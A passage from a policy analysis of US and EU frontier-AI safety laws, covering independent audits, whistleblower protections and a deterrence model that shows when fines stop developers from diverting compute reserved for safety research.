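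The Act does not mention budgets or shares of compute. But the auditor must assess compliance with the whole of Section 10, and that gives at least three possible reasons to examine them:

- The developer has put a resource commitment in its framework. The auditor then has to check it, because following the framework is a legal duty.
- The developer has made a public claim about compute for reducing catastrophic risk. Section 10 contains a ban on false statements much like California's, so the auditor could ask for the records behind the claim.
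- The auditor must give a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. A head of safety who cannot get chips for required tests is arguably not empowered.

The last of these is the weakest. A developer could object that its chip allocations have nothing to do with its controls. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the two sides might argue over what that covers. If a developer had promised nothing about compute and published no figures, the auditor would have little reason to calculate the share used for safety.

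The Act's rules on auditor independence are fairly strict. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm like Accenture, which has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It chooses the redactions itself, on grounds that include trade secrets and cybersecurity, and sends the state the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. If an auditor found that a developer had missed its own compute target, the developer could redact the figure by claiming it was a trade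 secret. It would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allowed. The auditor must also state whether the developer substantially complied, which would be much harder to hide than the figure.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to the California and Illinois laws, but neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has instead tried to create a supply of qualified auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks. He also signed AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

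GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers do not have to hire an approved organisation or undergo an audit. The law gives them a mild incentive to be audited, since a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit to the state's standards as relevant evidence. A developer could ask an approved organisation to certify its safety compute, but because this is voluntary, a developer with something to hide would not seek certification.

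AB 1405 may matter more if California later requires audits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version from 2025 applied to audits that another state law required, and made auditors enrol with the state before conducting them. That version also had the state keep reports about auditors and share them with other agencies for enforcement. These reports could help expose a lenient auditor even if the developers that hired it were satisfied.

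Two members of Congress from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that it would have the federal government license and supervise the organisations that audit large developers. A federal law could also override the state laws, as SB 53 acknowledges. If it did so with weaker audits, Illinois could lose the only compulsory audits in the country. Illinois does let developers comply through an equivalent federal regime, but only if the audits are at least substantially as strict as its own.

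| Law or draft | Independent audit | Could the auditor examine budgets or compute shares? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | Evaluators could report on the compute they received; the AI Office could ask for more |
| California SB 53 | None required | No auditor, but the attorney general could investigate a false claim |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | No auditor |
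| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Yes, if the developer has made a relevant commitment or claim; otherwise doubtful |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Only if the developer agrees |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of auditors | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Compulsory, by licensed organisations | Depends on the final scope |

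The four-year term of OpenAI's pledge ends in July 2027, before the first audit under the Illinois law. Unless OpenAI agrees to an audit sooner, or a court or regulator obtains the records, the deadline will pass without an independent check.

### What an employee can safely report

An employee may know about a diversion long before an auditor does. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law.

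A safety researcher whose team received 2 percent of compute while the company publicly claimed 10 percent could go to the attorney general, because the false claim might be a violation. A researcher at a company that had never published a figure would have a weaker case for whistleblower protection. Having too few chips is not in itself a violation, and it may be hard to show that the shortage creates a specific and substantial danger.

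SB 53 does not include outside evaluators on its list of people to whom an employee may safely speak. A researcher who shows METR a log of refused requests would have to rely on the developer's permission or on some other law for protection. After the three dismissals at OpenAI, this gap may discourage others from speaking to evaluators. Legislators could close it by adding to the list any auditor whom the developer has formally admitted.

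The engineers who run the scheduling software could have the best evidence about compute, but they might not count as covered employees under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still applies to them, so they can report violations under that law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the final version of SB 53 does not itself protect them.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. The employee gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, though none of them sees a report that accuses them. A complaint about compute could therefore reach the directors whom Anthropic's Trust elected, or the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, without depending on executives to pass it on.

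In California, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a concern can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois has similar rules against retaliation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

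### When a penalty deters diversion

A developer that cares only about money will divert a reserve if it expects to gain more than it loses. Let G be the gain from diversion, F the penalty, and p the chance that a regulator both discovers the diversion and proves it. The penalty deters the developer only if

p × F > G.

If a law fined developers 3 percent of annual turnover for diverting money or compute reserved for safety, a developer with turnover of $40 billion would face a fine of $1.2 billion. The EU's AI Act sets the same percentage as its maximum for providers of general-purpose models. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected fine would be $240 million, so a developer that gained $300 million from the diversion would still profit on average.

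A gain of that size does not require many chips. At Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of serving cost in the first half of 2026, the company would bring in $300 million from $44 million of compute, which is about two and a half weeks of its estimated safety compute. Extra chips would probably earn less than the average, so a developer might have to divert several times as much compute to bring in $300 million.

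The table shows what happens as detection improves.

| Chance of detection and proof | Expected cost of a $1.2 billion fine | Fine needed to match a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 million | $3 billion (7.5% of turnover) |
| 20% | $240 million | $1.5 billion (3.75%) |
| 25% | $300 million | $1.2 billion (3%) |
| 50% | $600 million | $600 million (1.5%) |
| 90% | $1.08 billion | $333 million (0.8%) |

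Raising the chance of detection from 20 to just over 25 percent would make diversion unprofitable in this example. A second source of information could achieve this. If an auditor and a protected whistleblower each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the diversion, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 36 percent, and the expected fine would rise to $432 million. An audit of complete logs would probably detect diversion much more than 20 percent of the time.

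The fines in American state laws are too small to deter a profitable diversion, even if every violation were detected. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the fines would exceed a $300 million gain only after about 100 separate violations. These laws can still embarrass a developer and produce evidence for other cases.

The EU maximum is large enough, but to impose it the Commission would have to prove a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to manage a systemic risk properly. A broken promise alone would not be sufficient. A regulator might also fine a first offender far less than the maximum. If the developer in the example expected a fine of $400 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75 percent.

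Disgorgement helps only when combined with another penalty. If a court only made the developer surrender its $300 million gain, a developer with a 20 percent chance of being caught would lose $60 million on average and still come out $240 million ahead. Adding disgorgement to the $1.2 billion fine brings the expected cost to $300 million, which equals the gain. If exposure also cost the developer $500 million in lost customers and departing staff, the expected cost would rise to $400 million, and diversion would no longer be profitable on average.

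Damage to its reputation could cost a developer much more than any fine. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so a 0.1 percent fall in its share price would cost shareholders $1.5 billion. But the price might not fall, because some investors might welcome the news that a company had moved chips from safety research to paying customers. Researchers and governments would be more likely to object, but OpenAI's experience suggests that their objections may come too late to save the safety team.

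The formula treats a developer as a single decision-maker, but shareholders pay the fine and an executive decides how the chips are used. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch may ignore a fine that the company might pay three years later. Personal penalties would change that incentive, and Florida has already named Altman as a defendant. A board could act faster by withholding part of an executive's pay until an auditor confirms that the safety team received its compute.

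The formula also works badly when the gain is very large. A developer that believes three months of extra capability research will put it permanently ahead of its rivals may value the diversion at far more than $1.2 billion. No plausible fine would deter that developer, even if it were sure to be caught. A regulator would need the power to stop the diversion or to delay the model that benefited from it.

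A judge who finds that a developer had a legal duty to maintain its safety reserve can sometimes order it to return diverted chips and report its allocations every month. The reports would make a second diversion easier to detect, and a developer that disobeyed the order would risk punishment for contempt of court. In an urgent case, the judge could issue a temporary order before trial. The attorney general would still need to know about the diversion while it was happening and have a promise or statute clear enough for a judge to enforce.
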